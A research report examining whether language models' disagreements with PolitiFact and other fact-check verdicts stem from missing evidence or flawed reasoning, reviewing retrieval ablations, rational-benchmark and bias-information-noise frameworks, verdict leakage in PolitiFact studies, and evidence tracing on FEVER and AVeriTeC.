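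A right answer in the no-evidence condition may come from PolitiFact's article in the model's training data rather than from reasoning. Invented claims, such as the one about Acme, rule this out because their facts can't have been in the training data. A right answer about them has to come from the packet, inference or luck.

Inferred facts are also less reliable than stated ones. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 language models on questions about probabilities. When the text stated the base rate (how often something happens in general), every model reported it correctly. When the models had to infer a probability, 14 leaned towards optimism and two towards pessimism. Differences between models explained 35% of the variation in this lean, while the subject area explained less than 4%.

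Reading a stated number is much easier than estimating one, so it isn't surprising that the lean disappeared when the model was given the number. But a retrieval ablation would then classify the error as an information gap, even though the fault lay in how the model estimated. The ablation can only show that evidence would have been enough to fix the error, and better reasoning might have been enough too.

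### The best score the evidence allows

So far, we have measured the value of evidence by a real model's score, so the answer changes with the model. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead use the score of a hypothetical agent that makes perfect use of whatever it sees. They wanted to know whether people do badly with a chart because it contains little useful information or because they use that information poorly.

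The agent has to choose an action *a* before learning the true state *θ*. It may first see a signal *v*, and a scoring rule *S*(*a*, *θ*) rewards the choice. For predicted verdicts, the state would be the fact-checker's rating, the signal would be the packet, and the action would be the predicted rating. The framework compares two scores:

- The *rational baseline*, R∅ = max over *a* of E[*S*(*a*, *θ*)], is the best average score without the signal.
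- The *rational benchmark*, R_V = E[max over *a* of E[*S*(*a*, *θ*) | *v*]], is the best average score when the agent chooses after seeing the signal.

The difference, Δ = R_V − R∅, is the value of the information.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a decision about salting a car park. The chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally likely, and a forecast chart shows which it is. Salting when there is no frost loses 10 points, and failing to salt before a frost loses 100. Without the chart, the chance of frost averages about 8% and the best policy is never to salt, for an average score of −7.96. With the chart, the best policy is to salt when the chance is 10.56% or 15.87%, which raises the average score to −5.69. The chart can therefore improve the score by 2.27 points, and someone who averages −7 with it has achieved about 42% of that improvement.

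In the two-by-two example, suppose a rational agent could reach 90% from the gold packets. The weak reader would fall 30 points short of that score, and the strong reader would fall 6 points short. These figures don't depend on the order of the changes, because the agent's score is the same whichever reader the builder uses.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) extends the idea to two sets of signals. The information gain of V₁ over V₂ is R(V₁ ∪ V₂) − R(V₂), the improvement a rational agent would get from adding V₁ to V₂. If V₁ is the gold packet and V₂ is the retrieved packet, the gain measures what the search missed, regardless of any reader's skill. If V₁ is the packet the predictor read and V₂ is its answers, the gain measures how much useful evidence the answers fail to reflect.

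This gain can't be negative, because a rational agent can ignore a signal that doesn't help. On AVeriTeC, a rational agent with Claude Opus 4.8's knowledge would have done at least about as well with the retrieved passages as without them. So the model's accuracy dropped because it failed to use the passages properly, however poor the search was.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found a milder case when it compared language models with a fully informed rational forecaster. The models predicted the next values of a number series whose rule the experimenter knew. Forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, were close to rational one step ahead but showed human-like biases over longer horizons. Giving the models a detailed description of how the series was generated could make their forecasts worse.

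**Applying it to verdicts.** Calculating R_V requires knowing how often each packet goes with each verdict. The experimenter chose those probabilities in the salting example and the rule in the number series. But every fact-check has a different packet, so nobody can count how often a given packet led to False. A researcher could estimate R_V by sorting packets by a few features, such as whether an official figure contradicts the claim, but this loses some of the information. The researcher could instead use the best available model's score on fresh claims. Both estimates are likely to be too low, which makes readers seem to use the evidence better than they do.

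The benchmark is an upper limit only for agents that see the same signals, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) explains. A language model can also draw on its training, so it could beat a benchmark based on the packet alone. In the two-by-two example, the strong reader scores 54% without a packet.

Scoring by accuracy can also make useful evidence look worthless. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that a signal can change an agent's beliefs and still have no value for a particular decision. Suppose that 70% of claims are False, and that the packet raises the probability of False to 85% for half the claims and lowers it to 55% for the rest. A rational agent answers False every time, with or without the packet, and is right 70% of the time. If the agent gives probabilities instead, the packet reduces its mean squared error from 0.21 to about 0.19. An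 ablation scored only by accuracy would find no information gap.

Under this framework, the rate at which a second fact-checking team repeats the first team's verdicts is a cautious estimate of the agreement ceiling, and a good predictor can exceed it without any leakage. If 90% of teams would rate a claim False and 10% True, two teams agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that answers False agrees with 90% of teams.

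### Bias, information and noise

The rational benchmark measures how much a predictor loses by using evidence badly, but it doesn't separate the loss due to consistent bias from the loss due to erratic judgment. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of forecasting, the BIN model, that distinguishes the two.

In one example, a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the probability of two heads. With no other information, the probability is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip will say 0% if it was tails or 50% if it was heads, and this variation comes from information. A forecaster who is told about an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time would start from 36% instead of 25%, which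 is bias.

The mathematical version assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity *Z*\* with variance 1 decides the event, which happens if *Z*\* is above zero. The forecaster has an interpretation *Z* of the available signals. The three components are

- bias: *μ* = E[*Z*] − E[*Z*\*]
- information: *γ* = Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*)
- noise: *δ* = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*)

and the forecast is Φ(*Z* / √(1 − *γ*)), where Φ turns a value on the normal scale into a probability. Information runs from 0 to 1, and 1 would be omniscience. Noise has no upper limit.

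To compare two groups, Satopää and colleagues calculate how much each component contributes to the difference in Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. The contributions depend on the order in which the components are changed here too, so they average over all six orders, which gives the Shapley value. In an extreme case, one group has no information and so much noise that it answers 0% or 100% at random, for an error of 0.5, and the other group is perfect. If the first group gets full information first, its error stays at 0.5 until the noise is removed. If the noise is removed first, the error drops to 0.25, and full information removes the rest. On average, noise accounts for 0.375 of the difference and information for 0.125.

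Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The figures are for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. The superforecasters were the top 2% of the previous year's participants, and they worked in teams.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
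| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Lower noise removed 23.5% of the untrained group's error, lower bias 15.0% and better information only 8.1%, even though the superforecasters' information was almost twice the untrained group's. Everyone could follow the same public news, so much of that difference must come from what people looked for, what they took from the news and what teammates told them. "Information" in this model includes skill at searching and reading, so it is broader than the information gap of a retrieval ablation, and giving two predictors the same gold packet would not make their values of *γ* equal.

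The division between information and noise also depends on Satopää and colleagues' assumption that forecasters don't know how biased and noisy they are. If forecasters did know and corrected for it, their forecasts would look exactly like those of unbiased, noise-free people with information *γ*² / (*γ* + *δ*). For the untrained individuals in the table, this is about 0.08 instead of 0.32. If a developer has adjusted a language model's probabilities to match past results, the model might therefore look poorly informed when it is actually noisy.

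Applying the statistical model to verdicts requires probabilities and a yes-or-no outcome, so PolitiFact's six ratings would have to be reduced to two. It also requires many largely independent claims and a group of forecasters in each condition. In simulations with 100 questions, the estimates were usually within about 0.05 of the true values, but the tournament groups typically had more than 50 forecasters per question. Fifty runs of one language model would not be equivalent to such a group because they share the same misreadings, so several different models would be better.

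Using gold evidence as the treatment could give more informative results than AG − AR alone. If a predictor consistently demands more proof than PolitiFact does, this would appear as bias. Irrelevant passages that sway the verdict would add noise, while missing relevant passages would lower information. Noise here includes any variation unrelated to the outcome, so a model that gives identical answers on every run can still be noisy.

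Averaging several predictions is an easy partial check. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. If averaging the answers of several models removes much of the residual disagreement, the packets probably weren't the main problem.

A recent test of language models shows why bias needs to be separated from other sources of error. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about future scientific results, along with altered versions of the same questions. GPT-5.4 was right on 63.5% of the originals but only 39.7% of the altered versions, because it tended to answer Yes. After correction for this tendency, its accuracy was 49.9%, about the same as guessing. The model most prone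 to answering Yes was right on 93.2% of the originals, but its corrected accuracy was 45.3%.

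## Experiments on PolitiFact verdicts

By October 2024 PolitiFact had published about 25,000 ratings, each with an article explaining the decision. Researchers can compare a model's ratings with PolitiFact's and can also give the model the articles. But each article contains the verdict as well as the evidence, and an ordinary web search often finds the article. Both the gold-evidence and the retrieved-evidence conditions can therefore reveal the verdict to the model.

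### Fact-checkers' justifications as evidence

In 2018 Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan released LIAR-PLUS, a dataset that pairs 12,836 PolitiFact statements with the fact-checkers' justifications for their ratings. PolitiFact's articles usually end with a short summary of the reasons, which a program can extract. The team deleted every sentence containing the rating or a similar word so that models couldn't simply find the answer in the text. According to *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), the justifications average 89 words, about a tenth as long as the rest of the article.

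Deleting the rating from a fact-checking article doesn't always hide it. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) quotes the end of PolitiFact's article on Donald Trump's April 2016 claim that his rival Ted Cruz was "mathematically out of winning the race". PolitiFact's writer described the claim as "largely accurate" but in need of additional information, then rated it Mostly True in the final sentence. PolitiFact defines Mostly True as accurate but needing clarification or additional information, so a model that knows the definition could work out the rating even with that sentence deleted.

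*Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) presents a classifier that recognises text from fact-checking sites, and it classified 98.5% of the LIAR-PLUS justifications as such text. It may have relied on style, so the figure doesn't mean that 98.5% of them reveal the verdict. But a model that reads them gets a fact-checker's assessment, not just the evidence the fact-checker started with.

### Searching the web for evidence

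Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, came close to the full three-condition design. They used 1,200 PolitiFact claims, 800 to train a classifier and 200 for the final test. In the no-evidence condition, the classifier received the claim, the speaker and the venue. In the gold-evidence condition, it also received the fact-checker's justification without the sentence that contained the rating.

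To retrieve evidence, the team used a language model to break each claim into ten yes-or-no questions, then ran a Bing search on each one and kept ten pages. A second search picked out the four most relevant documents, which the language model summarised for the classifier. The search excluded PolitiFact's own pages and, in the strictest version, other fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim.

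| Evidence | Exact rating | Within one step | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 25.5% | 68.0% | 27.5 |
| Search, strictest version | 33.0% | 74.5% | 34.5 |
| Search, only PolitiFact excluded | 49.0% | 86.0% | 48.5 |
| Fact-checker's justification | 57.5% | 93.0% | 57.8 |

In the strictest version, retrieval raised accuracy by 7.5 points and missed another 24.5. With only PolitiFact excluded, it raised accuracy by 23.5 points and missed 8.5. The apparent information gap is almost three times as large when the search can't return other people's fact-checks. Chen and colleagues conclude that web search works largely because it finds fact-checks published after the claim. Excluding fact-checking sites isn't enough, because newspapers repeat verdicts. One search in the study returned an *Austin American-Statesman* article, published a month after the claim, that included PolitiFact's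 rating of Mostly False.

The strictest version is the relevant one for predicting a verdict that nobody has published yet, but it left out a lot of evidence. The team asked human annotators to answer 161 questions, drawn from PolitiFact's reasoning on 50 claims, using only the retrieved summaries. They could fully answer 43% of the questions and partly answer another 21%. Of the 50 claims, 36 had at least one question that they couldn't answer. The annotators often disagreed with one another, so these figures are approximate, but they point to an information gap without relying on the classifier's scores. Some of the missing facts weren't online, because checking them meant phoning or emailing somebody.

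Accuracy also depended on the search queries. When the team searched for the claim itself instead of the ten questions, accuracy was 24.5%, slightly lower than with no evidence.

Even with the justification, the classifier missed 85 of the 200 ratings, but 71 of those misses were only one step away on PolitiFact's scale, so it was usually roughly right about how true the claim was. The agreement ceiling for exact ratings limits how many of these near misses a better predictor could fix.

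Quelle and Bovet tested two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without training them on the task. They sampled 500 claims for each of the six ratings. In one condition, the models rated each claim from the statement, speaker and date alone. In the other, they could also run up to three rounds of Google searches and read previews of ten results from each. The search excluded PolitiFact's pages but had no date limit.

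The benefit of search depends on how finely one scores the answers. If the six ratings are reduced to true or false, GPT-4's accuracy averaged over the ratings rises from about 75% to 78% with search, but it falls from about 37% to 34% on the exact rating. GPT-3.5 improves on both measures, from 64% to 73% on true or false and from 25% to 28% on the exact rating.

Part of the change for GPT-4 may come from abstentions, since the models could answer "uncertain". Without search, GPT-4 gave one of the three false ratings to only 22.89% of claims. Yet its reported accuracy averaged 83% on false claims, which made up half the sample. If that figure covered all the false claims, GPT-4 would have given false ratings to at least 41% of the sample. The two numbers are consistent only if the accuracies leave out "uncertain" answers. In that case, the accuracies with and without search cover different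 claims, and the 3-point gain may not reflect better predictions.

Two of the wrong answers that Quelle and Bovet report show how hard it is to identify the cause of an error without a gold-evidence condition. In 2014, congressman Paul Ryan said that Miller Brewing was no longer a US company. PolitiFact rated this True, but the model answered False. Its search results included a page about a 2016 sale of Miller's brands, so the model may have judged the claim against the wrong year's ownership.

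The other claim was Trump's statement that the Obama administration had paid Iran $400 million in ransom. The model found the payment, noted that people disputed whether it was a ransom, and answered Half True. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False after experts told its reporters that the payment didn't amount to ransom. The model might have answered Mostly False if it had been given those interviews, or it might still have treated the word "ransom" as open to interpretation.

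### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's own articles

The study by DeVerna and colleagues, which first appeared in November 2025, is the closest published match to a full retrieval ablation on PolitiFact verdicts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims. The models predicted which of PolitiFact's six ratings each claim had received, or abstained by choosing "Not enough information".

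In the study's no-evidence condition, the models received only the claim and the name of the person or source that made it. In the second condition, some models could also use their built-in web search, with no sites excluded. In the third, called "Curated RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation), the models received summaries of PolitiFact articles. The team used GPT-3.5 to summarise the archive and stored more than 24,000 summaries in a database. For each claim, a search returned the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning. Two people checked 100 summaries against the original articles and found at most three with minor inaccuracies.

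The table gives macro F1 for some of the models, with six summaries in the curated condition.

| Model | No evidence | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
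| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Without evidence, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Their accuracy ranged from 20% to 32%, while always answering False would have been right on 31% of the claims. Three of the four models that reason at length before answering scored higher than their standard counterparts, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 0.03 lower.

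Web search raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini by 0.35, but slightly lowered the scores of both Google Gemini models. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page (Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 14 of 6,137 answers), and DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble retrieving useful sources.

The curated summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average, a figure that is large mostly because the scores started low. The largest increase was 351%, for a Llama model whose score rose from 0.15 to 0.66. The score for GPT-4o with web search rose by only 21%, but it reached 0.92, the best in the study. The number of summaries made little difference for most models.

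DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. In this report's terms, they attribute most of the disagreement with PolitiFact to an information gap.

### Could the models have copied the verdict?

Every summary in the curated condition ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The summary of the article about the claim was among the top six in 98% of searches, and usually came first. A simple program that found the right summary and copied its verdict would therefore have been 98% accurate, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. The models could have achieved their scores without weighing any evidence, although they may have weighed some.

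The models still had to work out which summary in each packet was about the claim, since a packet held up to six, each with its own verdict. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, often failed at this or at following the instructions. But matching a claim to a summary is much easier than deciding whether an exaggerated statistic is Half True or Mostly False.

Results for individual ratings also look more like copying than judgment. GPT-4o with web search and six summaries had F1 scores of 0.96 or 0.97 on the three middle ratings, which are usually the hard ones. In Quelle and Bovet's experiment, GPT-4 with Google search gave the exact rating on less than 4% of Half True claims. The classifier that Chen and colleagues trained had the fact-checker's reasoning without the rating, and it was still off by one rating on more than a third of all claims. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than that classifier,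 so this comparison isn't conclusive. Still, near-perfect separation of neighbouring ratings is what one would expect when the packet contains the rating.

Pants on Fire, which PolitiFact gives to claims that are false and ridiculous, was an exception. The same model identified only 64% of these claims, and the roughly 300 it missed made up about three-fifths of all its errors. It also gave False to more than 300 claims that had other ratings, so it probably called many of the Pants on Fire claims False. The summary search did worse on these claims than on others, but it missed the right summary for only about 2% of all claims, or roughly 120, so search failures can explain at most about half of the 300. For the rest, the model had the words "Pants on Fire" in its packet and either chose another answer or abstained, so it didn't always copy mechanically. Perhaps it tended to avoid calling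 a claim ridiculous, which would be a reasoning gap.

Other remaining errors look like abstentions rather than wrong ratings. When DeepSeek-V3 had six summaries, its ratings were right about 97% of the time, averaged over the six categories, but it found only 84% of the claims in each category. The prompt told models to abstain if the summaries weren't relevant, and they sometimes abstained even when they had the right summary.

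**Leakage through web search.** The web-search condition had a similar problem, because PolitiFact had already published an article on every claim and the models could read it. GPT-4o Search linked to the original article in 46% of its answers and GPT-4o mini Search in 44%. The models may have read it more often than they cited it. Both also often cited other fact-checkers, such as Snopes and FactCheck.org.

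The cited PolitiFact articles can't account for all of the gain from search. GPT-4o Search was right on 77% of claims. Even if every answer that linked to the original article was correct, the others were still right about 57% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o without search. Some of that difference could come from real evidence in news reports and on government sites, and some from other fact-checkers' verdicts or PolitiFact articles that the model read but didn't cite. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that fact-checks matter a lot, since about two thirds of the gain from searching disappeared when their search excluded fact-checking sites and later pages.

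### Why reasoning made so little difference

The experiment tested reasoning models in conditions where they had little information to reason from, so their small effect is weaker evidence than it seems that reasoning isn't the problem. The clearest example is the comparison between GPT-4o and o1, which the team also uses.

| | No evidence | Curated summaries | Gain from summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
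| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| o1 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Gain from o1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | |

Without evidence, a model can only estimate and rule things out, which may explain o1's advantage of 0.12. With the summaries, it can read the verdict, so reasoning can add little. The interaction of −0.11 therefore reflects the packets more than the models. Reasoning should matter most when a model has all the facts but hasn't been told what to conclude, and the study doesn't include that condition.

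The experiment shows that models of this generation couldn't reproduce PolitiFact's exact ratings from the claim alone. It also shows that a basic search can find an existing fact-check and that most of the models could then report its rating accurately. This is useful because politicians and social-media users repeat false claims, so a service could match new posts to old fact-checks without needing a model that can reach PolitiFact's conclusions on its own.

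The 98% success rate may be an overestimate even for that purpose. The team searched for each claim using PolitiFact's recorded wording and the speaker's name. The right summary could be harder to find when someone else repeats the claim in different words.

### Removing the conclusion as well as the verdict

To test reasoning, the packet should contain the facts from PolitiFact's article without its verdict or conclusion. Deleting the bracketed verdict from the existing summaries wouldn't be enough, because GPT-3.5 was given the verdict when it wrote them and was instructed to focus on the article's main conclusion. A summary that describes a claim as unsupported or misleading still reveals much of the verdict.

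A better packet would start from the body of the article and leave out the closing section that explains the ruling. The summariser wouldn't receive the verdict and would be prompted for figures, documents and what each interviewee said. A person would then remove any sentence that assessed the claim, though expert opinions that PolitiFact obtained as evidence could stay. For the claim about Iran, the packet would include what the experts said about the word "ransom" but not PolitiFact's view that Trump had ignored critical facts.

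The packet's other summaries can include earlier rulings on similar claims, since PolitiFact's editors consult them. But the experimenter should remove any ruling on the same claim made by another speaker, because the predictor could copy its verdict.

The same models would then rate each claim three times, once with these facts, once with the full summary and once with only the verdict line. If GPT-4o scored close to 0.90 with the facts, that would be much stronger support for the conclusion that missing information is the main limitation. If it scored much lower, some of the improvement in the original experiment must have come from being told the answer. The ratings made with only the verdict line would show how well the model can copy a verdict it is given.

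Chen and colleagues' justification condition approximates this test. Its macro F1 was 0.58, against 0.28 for the claim alone, so the evidence helped a lot, though many predictions still disagreed with the verdicts. However, the justifications still contained the fact-checkers' assessments, and the predictor was a small classifier trained on 800 claims. A current language model could do much better, or could rely more heavily on the hints in those assessments.

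*Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) provides more direct evidence on leakage. The team removed by hand all analysis written after the claim, along with cues from the fact-checkers, from the text for 2,982 PolitiFact claims. On a five-step scale, the models' macro F1 was 22% lower on average than with the unfiltered text. The score of the team's own system, in which three AI agents write questions, answer them and choose a rating, fell by 16.3%.

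A 22% reduction from 0.90 would leave about 0.70, still far above GPT-4o's 0.26 without evidence, so information would still account for most of the improvement. But the summaries in the study by DeVerna and colleagues included the rating itself, so removing it could lower the score by more than 22%. Filtering out analysis written after a claim can also remove facts that the reporter found while checking it, so the model loses information as well as hints.

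A packet can also contain reasoning without giving a verdict. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) tested classifiers trained on claims and on arguments a Llama model had written for and against each one. On LIAR-RAW, a set of PolitiFact claims, macro F1 was 56% lower when the classifier had only the claim. This drop doesn't measure an information gap, because the arguments contain Llama's interpretation of the evidence as well as the evidence. To separate the two, the researchers would need to give the classifier the underlying documents without Llama's arguments.

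### Models released in 2026

DeVerna and colleagues published their study in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on any released in 2026. The closest experiment with a 2026 model, the three-condition test of Claude Opus 4.8 on AVeriTeC, didn't use PolitiFact's scale.

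Newer models may need less evidence. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a check in which GPT-5.4 estimated, from 0 to 1, how misleading claims rated by PolitiFact were. Its average estimate was 0.37 for true claims, 0.55 for mostly true, 0.77 for mostly false and 0.90 for false, which matches PolitiFact's order. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini separated true from false claims much less clearly, with averages of 0.73 and 0.91. With a cut-off of 0.86 for sorting claims into true and false, its macro F1 was 0.70.

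These averages don't show how often GPT-5.4 would choose the exact rating. The sample also had far more false claims (1,758) than true ones (67).

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) suggests that progress is uneven. It compares seven commercial models on claims with some details redacted. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (guessing would score 0.50). GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called more than two thirds of the true claims false. PolitiFact rates far more claims False than True, so this tendency could inflate a model's accuracy there.

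Caution could replace misreading as the main source of the remaining disagreement. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 1,390 fake claims with evidence that explicitly contradicted them. It called 83% of them fake and only three claims real. *LiveFact* attributes most of the other errors to excessive caution, because the model declined to give a definite verdict. The claims came from recent news, not PolitiFact, but the pattern resembles the abstentions in the curated condition.

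## Tracing annotated evidence from the source collection to the verdict

PolitiFact's articles mix evidence with conclusions, so a cleaner gold-evidence condition needs a dataset that records the evidence separately, as FEVER and AVeriTeC do. An experimenter can then check whether a particular passage reached the model instead of inferring it from changes in accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues did this for 293 claims and found that a large gap between annotated and retrieved evidence can have little to do with missing information.

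### Two datasets with recorded evidence

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 short claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often changing the meaning. Annotators who hadn't seen the original sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and recorded the sentences that settled it. The team advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, so the labels aren't slow verdicts, but they are still useful for testing the method because the evidence behind them is recorded. A later set, FEVER 2.0, adds claims written to defeat automatic systems.

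Thorne and colleagues compared the sentences their system found with those the annotators had recorded as evidence. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no recorded evidence, so the team had to substitute a sentence from either the Wikipedia page closest to the claim or a random page.

| Stand-in for missing evidence | Accuracy with search | Accuracy with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence from the closest page | 52.1% | 80.8% |
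| Sentence from a random page | 50.4% | 88.0% |

The gap between search and gold evidence is 29 points with sentences from the closest page and 38 points with random sentences. The model can easily tell that a random sentence doesn't settle the claim, which raises the gold-evidence score without giving the model any more information about the other claims.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is closer to the slow verdicts of this report. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. An annotator turned each fact-check into questions, answered them from web pages and gave a verdict. A second annotator, who didn't see the fact-check, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the team discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. This procedure directly tests whether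 the evidence is sufficient. But it also removes some claims on which people read the same evidence differently, which are the claims where one would expect a reasoning gap.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran all three conditions with small models. The table gives F1 for each label and the average over the four labels.

| | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting evidence | Not enough evidence | Average |
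|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Web search | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Gold evidence | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The paper reports an average of 0.23 for web search, but its four label scores average 0.34. Gold evidence adds only 0.05 to 0.07 for three of the labels but 0.43 for "not enough evidence", so this one label accounts for more than two thirds of the gap. Annotators could mark a question as having no answer, which strongly hints that the evidence falls short.

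Later systems do better, but their figures are hard to compare. On AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports an accuracy of 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence. InFact, which is built on GPT-4o, reached 72.4% by searching archived web pages. Always answering "refuted" would score 61%.

The 2025 AVeriTeC competition used a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the system's evidence covers more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner scored 33.2%, even though the organisers had put the annotators' source documents in the collection. People who rated 198 samples of the retrieved evidence found 79% mostly or very relevant to the claim, but 41% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence. Some of those samples may have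 supported the right verdict with different facts, so a system can miss the annotators' evidence and still have the information it needs.

### Two collections for the same claims

Pavlíček and colleagues tracked the annotated evidence at each step from the store of passages, through the search candidates and the packet, to the model's verdict. A program then applies rules that can change the verdict. The main experiment used Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, a small model by current standards.

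The team checked every claim twice, with the same model and packet limits. The first time, the store held only annotated evidence, which for AVeriTeC meant one to ten of the annotators' question-and-answer pairs per claim. The second time, the system searched the full collection.

| Dataset | Claims | Store of annotated evidence | Accuracy with annotated evidence | Full collection | Accuracy with full collection |
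|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 100 | 46 passages | 81.0% | 20.8 million Wikipedia passages | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 93 | 52 passages | 74.2% | The same Wikipedia passages | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 100 | 282 question-and-answer pairs | 65.0% | 55.0 million passages from web pages | 36.0% |

The small stores come close to a gold-evidence condition, because a single search put the complete annotated evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The full collections are the retrieved-evidence condition. The differences in accuracy between the two conditions would therefore give information gaps of 19.0, 17.2 and 29.0 points, and all the 95% intervals exclude zero.

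Pavlíček and colleagues had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so these accuracies could overstate how well it does on new claims. They also ran the full-collection condition on 714 unused Wikipedia claims, where accuracy was 63.4% on FEVER and 52.4% on FEVER 2.0, not far from the original figures. They ran no such test on AVeriTeC.

Some FEVER claims have several alternative sets of evidence, each sufficient to settle the claim. Recovery is **complete** at a given stage if *P*, the set of annotated sentences found at that stage, contains every sentence in at least one of the claim's evidence sets *A* (*A* ⊆ *P*).

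For AVeriTeC, the measure differs between the conditions. With the small stores, every question-and-answer pair has to be present. The full collections contain archived pages instead of those pairs, so the team checked whether the system had found at least one passage from every page the annotators cited. This test is weaker in one respect, because the passage could come from an irrelevant part of a cited page.

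### The Labor Day claim

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the prosperity of the country. The search found the annotated sentence, in which the holiday is described as honouring those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting evidence. But it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program then looked for a passage the model had marked as supporting the claim, found none, and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

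For this claim, the model interpreted the evidence correctly but misreported its conclusion. When the program detected the inconsistency, it could only replace one wrong answer with another. A retrieval ablation would count the claim as residual disagreement, and an experimenter would probably call it a reasoning gap because the evidence was sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues could trace the error because they had saved the packet, the model's full reply and the final verdict.

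### Where the evidence was lost

For every wrong answer on a claim with annotated evidence, the team identified the first step at which some of that evidence was missing.

| Wrong answers on claims with annotated evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store, but not among the candidates | 0 | 28 |
| Among the candidates, but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
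| System failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The model had the complete evidence in 90% of these errors with the small stores, but in only 22% with the full collections. This may mean that reasoning limits the system when evidence is easy to find and that search limits it otherwise.

The figures for the full collections support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Only six AVeriTeC packets contained a passage from every cited page, so at most six AVeriTeC errors could be listed as having complete evidence. Nearly all the other AVeriTeC errors count as lost evidence, whatever caused them. The table also leaves out Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", because they have no annotated evidence to trace. The system made 51 further errors on those claims with the full collection.

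### Abstentions by the model and by the rules

With the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled "supported" or "refuted". The packet held the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, the model gave a different verdict and the program changed it to "not enough information".

The program applies four rules, and any verdict that fails one becomes "not enough information":

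- For a verdict of "supported" or "refuted", the model must have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- For "supported", the model must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If the marked passages point in both directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict is allowed only if they do.
- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second request asks the model whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

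| Reason for the wrong abstention | Source | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict contradicted the model's own reasoning | Rules | 5 |
| The verdict was right, but no passage had the matching mark | Rules | 3 |
| The check on who said what blocked the verdict | Rules | 8 |
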